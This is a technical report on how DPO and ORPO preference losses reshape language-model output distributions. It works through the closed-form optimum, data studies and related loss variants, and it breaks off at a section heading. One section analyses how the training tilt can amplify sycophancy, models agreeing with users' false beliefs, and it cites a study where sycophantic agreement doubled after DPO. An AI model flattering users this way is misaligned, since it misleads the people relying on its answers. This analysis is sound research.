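# How log-probability and odds-based preference objectives reshape language model output distributions

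## Preference pairs, log-probabilities and odds

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler route to the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which needs a second model to score responses and a lot of sampling. Among the many variants that followed, odds-ratio preference optimisation (*ORPO*, 2024) compares odds instead of probabilities, because this reduces the worse response's probability less sharply when preference training and ordinary fine-tuning happen in one step.

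Each of these losses contains only two responses per prompt, but the model assigns probability to vastly more. Because the total must stay at one, any probability the rejected response loses must go to other responses, though not necessarily to the chosen one.

### The probability of a response

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes the prompt and everything written so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of these token probabilities:

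π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The letter π stands for the policy, a reinforcement learning term that here means the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses.

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. At 150 such tokens, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the product to zero. Programs avoid this by adding the logarithms of the token probabilities, which gives the logarithm of their product. This text uses natural logarithms throughout, so each token in the example contributes −0.693 and the 100-token response has a log-probability of −69.3.

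A response's log-probability depends on its length as well as on how predictable its tokens are. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a log-probability of −138.6. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens and exponentiating removes the effect of length. This gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which here is 0.5 however many tokens there are. Losses that use this mean or its logarithm are called "length-normalised".

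Differences between log-probabilities are easier to interpret than the log-probabilities themselves. Replacing one token of the 100-token response with a token of probability 0.25, while the rest stay at 0.5, lowers the response's probability by only 4 × 10⁻³¹. It lowers the log-probability by 0.693, the logarithm of 2, because the response is now half as likely. Preference losses use such differences. The log-probability gap is the policy's log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

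### Odds and log-odds

The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of this ratio. A response with odds of 4 is four times as likely to appear as not.

| Probability p | Odds | Log-probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | −0.11 | 2.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.111 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | −4.61 | −4.60 |
| 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | −69.3 | −69.3 |

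Log-odds and log-probability differ noticeably near the top of the table and are nearly equal at the bottom. The log-odds equal log p − log(1 − p), and for small p the term −log(1 − p) is almost exactly p. So the log-odds exceed the log-probability by about 0.01 when p is 0.01, and by about 8 × 10⁻³¹ for the 100-token response, which is too small to show up in any practical computation.

For any response of ordinary length, a loss built on the odds of whole responses would therefore be practically the same as one built on their probabilities. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert writes ORPO's odds with the plain response probability, which taken literally would defeat the purpose of using odds. *RainbowPO* (2024), a comparison of preference losses, defines ORPO's p more fully as the length-normalised probability, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. This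 value falls in the upper part of the table, where odds and probabilities differ.

Some papers use "log-odds" for the logarithm of π(chosen) / π(rejected), which compares two responses rather than one response with all others. This report always uses "log-probability gap" for that quantity.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response and a rejected response, conventionally written y_w and y_l for "win" and "lose". Comparisons are popular because people find them easier than grading. Zhao (2026) notes in the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident about which of two responses is better.

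To learn from such labels one needs an assumption about where they come from. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r, and that the probability of one response beating another depends only on the difference of their rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. The preference odds are the probability that y₁ beats y₂ divided by the probability that y₂ beats y₁, and in this model their logarithm is the reward difference. Adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot show whether a response is good in absolute terms.

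The assumption restricts which preferences the model can represent. Suppose raters prefer A to B three times in four, and B to C three times in four. The preference odds are 3 in each case. Because reward differences add, the odds multiply, so the model requires odds of 9 for A over C, which is a 90% preference. Real raters may not show that preference, and the model cannot fit a group whose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Zhao defends the assumption as a local approximation that is useful because it gives a simple loss, and notes that real labels also reflect fatigue, ambiguity and honest disagreement about values, none of which a single reward can represent.

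### From supervised fine-tuning to the DPO loss

Developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to a pretrained model before preference training. SFT raises the log-probability of each token in the example responses, but its loss has no term that specifically penalizes bad responses.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds one. In the version that Rafailov and colleagues took as their starting point, developers sample pairs of responses from the SFT model, collect human preferences between them, and fit a reward model to those preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula. They then train the policy to maximise

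average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it, and is the average of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over responses sampled from the policy. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two responses and the policy splits it 90 to 10, the KL divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. The divergence is not symmetric, and would be 0.51 if the two models swapped roles. The objective subtracts β times the divergence from the reward, so the penalty for this shift is 0.37 when β is 1 and 0.037 when β is 0.1. A smaller β therefore lets the policy move further from the reference model.

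Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Preserving output diversity was therefore part of the case for the penalty from the start.

DPO keeps this objective and drops the reward model. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective has a closed form, which the next section derives, and that form makes it possible to write the reward in terms of the policy itself. What remains is a loss on preference pairs:

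L_DPO = −log σ( β × { [log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)] − [log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)] } )

The margin, Δ, is the policy's log-probability gap minus the reference model's gap. The sigmoid of βΔ gives the probability the policy implies for the observed preference, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

Suppose the reference model assigns a log-probability of −69.3 to the chosen response and −65.0 to the rejected one. The gap is −4.3, so the rejected response is more likely. Training starts from the reference model, where the margin Δ is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Later, the policy assigns log-probabilities of −68.3 and −74.0, a gap of 5.7, so Δ is 5.7 − (−4.3) = 10. With β = 0.1, the implied preference probability is σ(1) = 0.73 and the loss is 0.31.

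Much of the trouble with DPO arises because its loss depends on the gap between the policy's two log-probabilities, not on their individual values. Subtracting 10 from both makes the chosen response about 22,000 times less likely, but the loss stays at 0.31.

Lambert implements the loss in four lines of code that take four summed log-probabilities per pair, two from each model. The reference model never changes, so a program can compute its log-probabilities in advance.

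Values of β are not always comparable between papers. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) fine-tuned a closed model, GPT-4.1 mini, through OpenAI's DPO service with coefficients from 2 down to 0.05, but reports their reciprocals, so a larger reported number means stronger pressure. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open model family, lists β = 25 for a DPO stage with a length-normalised loss and β = 0.1 for another stage. For two responses of 250 tokens each, 25 times a per-token margin equals 0.1 times a summed one, so the two settings are much closer than they look.

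### Where these losses are in use

Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, names Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among the earlier models that used DPO or a variant. The method is still common in open models, though it now tends to be used alongside reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open reasoning model trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote every chosen response in its preference pairs and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote every rejected response, so nobody judged the pairs individually. Further SFT on the large model's responses made Olmo 3 worse, but DPO on the pairs raised the 7B version's score from 57.6 to 62.7 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and from 67.8 to 75.1 on a coding benchmark. Its score on the easier MATH benchmark fell from 94.4 to 92.4. These results show that a model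 can learn something from the contrast between two responses that it cannot learn from the better response alone.

It can also teach unintended behavior. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traced a 7B Olmo 3 model through its training stages and found that its rate of sycophantic agreement, siding with the user regardless of merit, more than doubled after DPO. The DPO data combined 125,000 strong-against-weak pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. *Limite 1B* (2026) trained a small mathematics model on the mathematics part of Olmo 3's reasoning pairs, between distillation and reinforcement learning. The model's AIME 2025 score rose by 3.4 points, but its score on the harder BeyondAIME fell by 4.9, and its average response to an AIME 2025 problem grew from about 27,700 tokens to 35,500.

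All of those runs were offline, meaning the pairs existed before training began. Online DPO instead samples fresh responses from the current policy, has a judge or reward model rank them, and trains on the ranked responses. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that its online stage beat the offline variant and helped with faults such as responses that never end. The comparison in Apertus 1.5 is cleaner because both versions started from the same 8B SFT model. That model scored 80.2 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Offline DPO left the score almost unchanged at 80.0, while online DPO raised it to 86.1. The two runs also differed in their judges and settings, so the source of the responses may not explain the whole gap.

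Not every training recipe uses DPO. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists three stages in its reinforcement learning phase, including RLHF but not DPO. Lambert thinks DPO leads to a solid model but not the best one, and that it helps most in recipes that rely heavily on other models' outputs.

### The minimum of the loss, the trained model and its samples

People often conflate three distributions when they argue about what DPO does to a model. One is the distribution that minimises the loss. It depends on the preferences, the reference model and β, and can be worked out on paper. Zhao treats the closed form as an idealised calculation over a finite set of responses, since no program could enumerate every response a real model might give.

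β and the data determine the minimum of the DPO loss, but training may end elsewhere. Lambert's statement that DPO steps exactly to this solution is a fair description of the minimum but not of an actual run. The Olmo 3 team made one pass over the data, and tuned the amount of data along with the learning rate because they had found that stopping early mattered for performance. Two runs with the same β but different stopping points will generally finish at different distances from the reference model.

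Users read samples from the trained model, and the sampling settings change its distribution again. The main setting, temperature (T), raises each token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so a temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and one above 1 flattens it. Another setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their total probability reaches p. Entropy, the average negative log-probability of tokens drawn from a distribution, measures how spread out that distribution is. It is zero when one token is certain and largest when all tokens are equally likely.

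The Olmo 3 evaluations used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. For three candidate tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this temperature changes the probabilities to 0.73, 0.23 and 0.04. The first two sum to more than 0.95, so top-p removes the third, and the final probabilities are 0.76, 0.24 and 0. Entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.55 nats with no change to the model's weights. The diversity of samples drawn at such settings therefore reflects the decoder as well as the training.

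Temperature also acts on one token at a time. Sampling every token at a temperature of 0.6 is not the same as raising the probabilities of whole responses to the power 1/0.6, because the probabilities are rescaled separately at each step. In online DPO, temperature also affects training because it affects which responses are generated and judged. Ministral 3 sampled its candidates at a temperature of 0.7, and Apertus 1.5 at 1.0.

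## The DPO optimum as a power of the preference odds

With enough labels and a policy that can represent any distribution, the minimum of the DPO loss has an exact formula. There, the ratio between the probabilities of two responses is their ratio in the reference model multiplied by the preference odds to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the exponent is 10, so a mild preference among raters becomes near-certainty in the model. The derivation first finds the best policy for a known reward and then eliminates the reward.

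### The best policy for a known reward

Take a single prompt and leave x out of the notation. The RLHF objective, reward minus β times the KL divergence, is then a sum over all possible responses:

Σ π(y) × [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising

Σ π(y) × [ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − r(y) / β ]

The term r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), so the bracket equals the logarithm of π(y) divided by π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β). These products do not sum to one, but dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

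π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

In terms of π*, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z. Z depends only on the reference model, the reward and β, so the policy affects only the divergence. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the unique optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues give this proof in an appendix and credit the form of the solution to earlier work.

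Suppose three responses have reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, multiplying each probability by exp(reward/β) gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Their sum, Z, is 2.79, and dividing by it gives the optimal policy's probabilities, 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. With β = 0.5, these probabilities become 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. Statisticians call this reweighting an exponential tilt. Because it multiplies the reference probabilities, a response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero however high its reward.

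### Eliminating the reward

Z is a sum over every response the model could write, so nobody can compute π* this way for a real language model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward instead:

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

The last term is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. The difference r(a) − r(b) is then β times the margin Δ between a and b, and the Bradley–Terry model gives P(a beats b) = σ(βΔ). Replacing π* with the trainable policy and fitting this formula to the labels by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss, −log σ(βΔ).

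This change of variables can represent any preferences that a reward function can. Comparisons determine a reward only up to a constant for each prompt, so we can group rewards that differ only by such constants into families. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, if the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, each family has exactly one member of the form β log(π/π_ref).

The minimum also follows directly from the loss. Suppose a fraction p of raters prefer a to b. Over many labels, the average loss for the pair is

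−p log σ(βΔ) − (1 − p) log σ(−βΔ)

This is smallest when σ(βΔ) equals p, which means that βΔ is the logarithm of the preference odds. Dividing by β and exponentiating gives

π*(a) / π*(b) = [ π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ] × [ P(a beats b) / P(b beats a) ]^(1/β)

*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) states the result in this form, which contains neither a reward nor Z.

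### What a 60% preference becomes

Suppose responses a and b are equally likely under the reference model, and 60% of raters prefer a. The preference odds are then 1.5. With β = 1, a is 1.5 times as likely as b under the optimal policy, which matches the raters' 60 to 40 split. With β = 0.5, the ratio is 1.5², or 2.25, and a gets 69.2% of their combined probability. With β = 0.1, the ratio is 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7, and a gets 98.3%. The table repeats the calculation for other preferences.

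| Raters preferring a | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51.0% | 52.0% | 59.9% |
| 55% | 55.0% | 59.9% | 88.1% |
| 60% | 60.0% | 69.2% | 98.3% |
| 75% | 75.0% | 90.0% | 99.998% |

The percentages are shares of the combined probability of a and b, because the identity does not determine that total. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and β = 0.5 for summarisation. A response preferred by a 40% minority would therefore make up almost a third of the samples at β = 0.5 and under 2% at β = 0.1. A later section discusses this loss of diversity.

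The reference ratio can also outweigh the preference. In the previous section's worked example, the reference model's log-probability was 4.3 lower for the chosen response than for the rejected one. At β = 0.1, a 60% preference adds ten times log 1.5, or 4.05, to this log-ratio of −4.3. The sum is −0.25, so the optimal policy still favours the rejected response, by 56% to 44%. Such pairs are probably not rare, because six or seven extra tokens of probability 0.5 are enough to produce a reference gap of 4.3.

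Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, show that in general the optimum ranks the chosen response first only if the reference gap exceeds −(r_w − r_l)/β, where r_w and r_l are the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. They conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only when this holds for every pair, and otherwise optimise different objectives. The condition is correct, but the conclusion does not seem to follow. The substitution that leads to the DPO loss is valid whatever the sign of the gap, and with enough Bradley–Terry labels DPO's minimum in the example is the same −0.25 that RLHF would reach. They also accept that when the condition fails, RLHF favours the rejected response as the best trade between reward and penalty. Both methods then share a target that a developer may not want. Yang and colleagues propose adding a constraint to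 the RLHF objective that favours policies ranking the chosen response first.

### What the derivation assumes

If the raters do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, there may be no policy that satisfies the identity for every pair. The circular preferences in the previous section, for example, would require three ratios above one that multiply to one, which is impossible. The policy that minimizes the loss is then a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears. The next section describes this compromise as a kind of voting rule.

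The comparisons must also link the responses. If raters compared a with b and b with c, the ratio of a to c follows. If they never compared any response in one group with any in another, the loss fixes the probability ratios within each group but not between the groups. A typical dataset has one pair per prompt, so it fixes only one of an astronomical number of ratios. The probabilities of all other responses then depend on how the network generalises from other prompts, which the closed form does not describe.

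Finally, the derivation lets the policy be any distribution, but a network with a few billion parameters is far more restricted. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyzes what DPO finds in that case. Every policy implies a reward, β log(π/π_ref), so a restricted set of policies implies a restricted set of rewards. When the true reward lies outside that set, DPO selects the reward in the set that minimizes the KL divergence between the true and predicted preferences, with each pair weighted by its number of comparisons.

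Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 3 and 1 and a uniform reference model. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can raise A only by lowering B. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. A usually wins these, so the DPO loss is lowest at a positive θ, which is close to 1 when β = 1. A's probability rises from 33% to 67%, while B, the best response, falls from 33% to 9%. The average reward drops from 2 to 1.85. The data include some comparisons with B, so missing coverage does not explain the drop. Two-stage RLHF with the same policy could not end below the reference model's average reward, because it can always stay at the reference, where the penalty is zero. The example shows that DPO can reverse a preference even with unlimited clean labels. However,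 a one-parameter policy is much simpler than a language model, and the example does not show how often this happens in practice.

### Chosen and rejected responses as two distributions

Many preference datasets do not come from raters who follow a Bradley–Terry model. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, therefore describe the optimum in terms of the data alone. Let π_w be the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and π_l the distribution of rejected ones. If each pair consists of independent draws from the two, the optimum is

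π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × [ π_w(y) / π_l(y) ]^(1/β)

The paper's proof uses functional derivatives, but the pairwise identity gives the same result. A pair with a chosen and b rejected has frequency π_w(a) × π_l(b), and the opposite pair has frequency π_w(b) × π_l(a). Dividing the first frequency by the second gives the preference odds, and the power 1/β follows as before, with the logarithm of π_w/π_l replacing the reward.

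The formula depends heavily on the chosen and rejected responses being independent. When raters compare only a with b and 60% prefer a, then a makes up 60% of the chosen responses and 40% of the rejected ones. At β = 1, the formula would give a 2.25 ratio of a to b, or 69% for a, but the correct figure is 60%. The error arises because b is always rejected when a is chosen, and vice versa. Independence is much more plausible for data like Olmo 3's pairs of responses from a large and a small model. With a plain DPO loss, the target for such data is the reference model with each response reweighted by the ratio of its probability under the large model to its probability under the small one, raised to the power 1/β.

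Pan and colleagues infer that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. They argue that the ratio π_w/π_l can be similar for two sets of rejected responses that differ only where chosen responses are rare. They also point out that with β = 1 and rejected responses drawn from the reference model, the target is exactly π_w, and they consider it unreasonable to expect a model much better than its chosen responses. At smaller β, however, the formula allows the target to be much better than the chosen responses. Suppose the reference model writes good and bad responses equally often, the rejected responses come from it, and 60% of the chosen responses are good. At β = 0.1, the target then produces good responses 98.3% of the time. This may partly explain why DPO improved Olmo 3 even though fine-tuning on the same chosen responses made it worse.

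Their experiments started from an SFT version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A reward model ranked five responses to each prompt from best to worst, and the team trained on different combinations of these responses. The scores below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares answers and a correction removes the advantage of longer ones. The SFT model scored 12.7.

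| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |

Improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response moved the score by less than 3. In a separate comparison with identical chosen responses, almost halving the quality gap lowered the score by only 1.4 points. This supports the inference about chosen responses, at least for this model and benchmark. But the low-against-worst pairs had already raised the score by 13.1 points, more than all the later improvements in the chosen response combined.

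Pan and colleagues also analysed a form of online DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy generates the rejected ones. For small β, the gradient is approximately the SFT gradient on the chosen responses plus a weak pull towards the reference model. On the same prompts, this method scored 37.6, compared with 35.8 for further SFT.

One of their theorems is too strong. It states that a response absent from the comparisons keeps its probability after a gradient step. That cannot hold exactly in an ordinary softmax model, which exponentiates scores and rescales them to sum to one. Suppose the chosen, rejected and absent responses have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If a step raises the chosen response's score by 0.1 and lowers the rejected one's by 0.1, the rejected response loses more probability than the chosen one gains, and the absent response rises to 0.308. In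 a real network, shared parameters change the absent response's probability further, in directions the formula does not predict.

### A Bayesian reading

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, interpret the same optimum using Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the trained policy as the posterior. The ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) is then proportional to the likelihood of some evidence given y, such as evidence that the response is safe. They call this ratio, rescaled to sum to one, the differential information distribution. For the three responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, the distribution is 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, whatever the reference probabilities.

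On this reading, the exponent 1/β is the number of independent pieces of evidence. At β = 0.1, the optimum for a 60% preference is the posterior after ten pieces, each favouring a by 1.5 to 1, although the raters supplied only one.

Won and colleagues then turn the problem around and look for the rejected responses that would lead DPO to a desired target π*. They assume that the chosen responses come from the reference model, because developers often fine-tune that model on the chosen responses first. The answer is

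π_l(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × [ π_ref(y) / π*(y) ]^β

The formula of Pan and colleagues gives the same result when π_w equals π_ref. It suggests that rejected responses should be common exactly where the target should have less probability than the reference model, rather than being as bad as possible or as similar as possible to the chosen ones. Since the formula requires already knowing the target, it is more useful for analysis than for collecting data.

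Won and colleagues generated synthetic pairs that met this condition and trained simple softmax models on them with several losses. DPO came closest to the target, ahead of ORPO and three others. This confirms the algebra but doesn't show that real data meet the condition. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two real instruction-following datasets at four values of β, using either DPO's implied reward, β log(π/π_ref), or the simpler β log π. The version with the reference model got higher scores from a separate reward model. Won and colleagues take this as a sign that the preferences describe a change from the reference model rather than the target itself. The evidence is indirect, because the reference term could also raise scores by keeping the policy close to fluent text.

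They also estimated the entropy of the differential information. On one dataset, UltraFeedback, it ranged from 464 to 696 nats depending on β, compared with 375 for the reference model. They argue that learning information with such high entropy spreads the policy's probability more widely, and that this explains why chosen responses often lose probability during DPO. Their argument for this link is qualitative, and a later section compares it with other explanations.

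### Different losses with the same minimum

Kim and colleagues use the pairwise identity to build a family of losses. For each labelled pair they define a model ratio, R = e^(−βΔ), so the DPO loss becomes log(1 + R). At the minimum, R equals the odds that raters prefer the rejected response, which are 0.67 when they prefer the other response 60% of the time. DPO training therefore matches the model ratio to these odds, and losses based on other measures of mismatch can do the same.

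Their measures are Bregman divergences. A Bregman divergence starts from a convex function h, draws the tangent to h at the estimate, and measures how far h lies above that tangent at the true value. The true ratio is unknown, since the data contain only labels, but Kim and colleagues show that an equivalent loss needs only R:

h′(R) × R − h(R) − h′(1/R)

Bregman preference optimisation is a family of objectives, each defined by a choice of h. Every member has the same minimum as DPO if the policy is flexible enough. The choice of h changes only how strongly each preference pair influences the policy during training.

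With DPO, the pull on the margin is proportional to R/(1 + R), which falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.09 when R reaches 0.1. Scaled Basu's power divergence, the version that performed best in the reported tests, has an adjustable exponent λ. With λ = 0.5, its pull also starts at 0.5 but rises to 0.80 when R reaches 0.1, so training concentrates on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. If some raters disagree, their labels eventually balance this pull, but if every label for a pair favors the same response, the loss has no lower bound.

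The main test trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, with the same β, learning rate and batch size for each loss. GPT-4 compared the outputs with the dataset's preferred responses.

| Method | Win rate (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 33.5 | 3.51 |
| DPO | 48.5 | 2.80 |
| Scaled Basu's power | 57.0 | 3.01 |

The three other new members of the family had win rates between 48.5% and 51.0% and entropies between 2.80 and 2.91. All of these losses have the same theoretical minimum as DPO, so an 8.5-point difference in win rate must come from limited training, data or capacity. Variants that replaced the KL penalty with another divergence, which changes the target, mostly did better on one measure and worse on the other. One of them kept an entropy of 3.35 but won only 34.5% of comparisons. The new loss also improved on DPO in a larger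 model, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, where it raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 15.1% to 19.1%.

### Sharpening the reference model or its tokens

The exponent 1/β applies only to the preference odds, not to the reference ratio. If the reference model splits its probability 60 to 40 between two responses and raters are evenly divided, the optimum stays at 60 to 40 for every β. Raising the reference ratio to the power 10 would give the first response 98.3%, the same figure as in the earlier example, even though raters prefer neither response.

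A small change to the loss adds this second kind of power. Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, multiplies the reference model's log-probability gap by a separate coefficient, γ, where DPO uses β for both gaps. Repeating the derivation with this loss gives

π(a) / π(b) = [ π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ]^(γ/β) × [ P(a beats b) / P(b beats a) ]^(1/β)

When γ = β, this is ordinary DPO. A larger γ sharpens the reference model, a smaller one flattens it, and γ = 0 removes it. Cho wants the extra coefficient because two reference models can rank all responses identically but differ in sharpness, and they then lead to different targets under ordinary DPO.

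Raising the preference odds to a power above one can make the policy's distribution more even than the reference model's. Suppose the reference model assigns 10% probability to response a and 90% to response b, and 60% of raters prefer a. At β = 0.2, the preference odds of 1.5 become 1.5⁵, or 7.6, and the policy assigns 46% to a. The entropy of the choice between a and b rises from 0.33 to 0.69 nats. Output diversity falls when raters and the reference model favour the same responses, but it can rise when they disagree.

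Both powers act on complete responses, whereas the sampling temperature acts on each token. *Sharpen Without Search* (Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two-token answers made from a vocabulary of two tokens, a and b. The first token is a with probability 0.6. After a, the second token is a with probability 0.9, and after b the two tokens are equally likely. The table compares squaring the probabilities of complete answers with sampling at a temperature of 1/2, which squares each token probability.

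| Answer | Original | Power of 2 on answers | Temperature 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.54 | 0.777 | 0.684 |
| ab | 0.06 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| ba | 0.20 | 0.107 | 0.154 |
| bb | 0.20 | 0.107 | 0.154 |
| Total starting with b | 0.40 | 0.213 | 0.308 |

Applying temperature at the first step uses only the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, while squaring the probabilities of complete answers also uses the probabilities of what follows. The two continuations of b are equally likely, so neither answer beginning with b has a high probability, and squaring reduces both.

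The distinction matters in real models too. Potraghloo and colleagues trained models to match their own distribution over complete answers, raised to the power 4. For a DeepSeek mathematics model that had already been through reinforcement learning, lowering the temperature from 1 to 1/4 left the MATH500 score unchanged at 47.1%. The new training raised it to 51.5% at a temperature of 1, a gain of 4.4 points with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 7.9. When they measured how much the training had sharpened a Qwen mathematics model, the strongest setting reached an exponent of about 2, half the target.

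The DPO optimum also transforms the distribution over whole responses. Its next-token probabilities are the reference model's, each multiplied by the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's continuations after that token. A user therefore cannot reproduce or undo this reweighting just by changing the temperature.

### When the tilt makes a behaviour more common

The closed form also predicts whether a type of response becomes more or less frequent. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply it to agreement with a user's false belief. Their β is the reciprocal of DPO's, so the formulas here translate it. Let p be the fraction of the reference model's responses that agree with the false belief. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over those responses and m₀ the average over the rest. After the tilt, the fraction that agree is

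p × m₁ / ( p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀ )

Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀, or equivalently, when agreement and exp(r/β) have a positive covariance under the reference model. If the reference model almost always or almost never agrees, 1 − p or p is close to zero, and moderate differences in reward change the agreement rate little.

When β is large, the comparison reduces to one of average rewards. When β is small, a few responses with very high rewards can decide the outcome. Suppose half of the reference model's responses agree with the user and half correct the user. Of those that agree, 90% have a reward of 0 and 10% have a reward of 3, for an average of 0.3. Every response that corrects the user has a reward of 0.5, so correction has the higher average reward. At β = 10, the fraction of responses that agree falls slightly, to 49.6%. At β = 1 it rises to 64%,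 and at β = 0.1, the usual setting, it is almost 100%.

Shapira and colleagues relate the average reward to raters' preferences. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, agreement has a higher average reward than correction exactly when the average log-odds of raters preferring it are positive, where the average is over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response. This condition can fail even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs. If they prefer it by 60% to 40% in nine pairs out of ten but prefer the correction by 99% to 1% in the tenth, the average log-odds are −0.09 and the correction has the higher average reward.

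To see how common such rewards are, they took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. They had a model write 64 responses per question that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher reward on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They then sampled several ordinary responses per question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy increased on questions where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others, as the theory predicted for this kind of selection. The experiment did not include DPO. The model was also explicitly instructed to agree or correct when writing the 64 responses of each kind, so these may not resemble what a model writes on its own.

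The closed form also suggests a correction, which subtracts β log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every agreeing response when that quantity is positive. This keeps agreement at its original rate while moving the policy as little as possible from the uncorrected optimum. In the example at β = 1, the penalty would be 0.57. Shapira and colleagues prove that this solution is unique but have not tested it in training, which would require a reliable detector of agreement.

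For DPO on pairs from two different models, log(π_w/π_l) replaces the reward in the same condition. Sycophancy then increases at the optimum if agreement is concentrated among responses that the stronger model is much more likely to write than the weaker one. This could be one reason Olmo 3's sycophantic agreement rose after DPO, since many of its preference pairs matched a stronger model's response with a weaker model's.

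## Near-unanimous, conflicting and unevenly sampled preferences

The DPO optimum raises the preference odds to the power 1/β, which only makes sense if those odds are finite. When every rater prefers the same response, the odds are infinite, and the rejected response gets zero probability whatever the value of β. This is true of every pair in a dataset with one label per pair. The formula also assumes that a single reward describes all raters. If none does, the optimum depends on which responses the raters compared.

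### Unanimous preferences and the KL penalty

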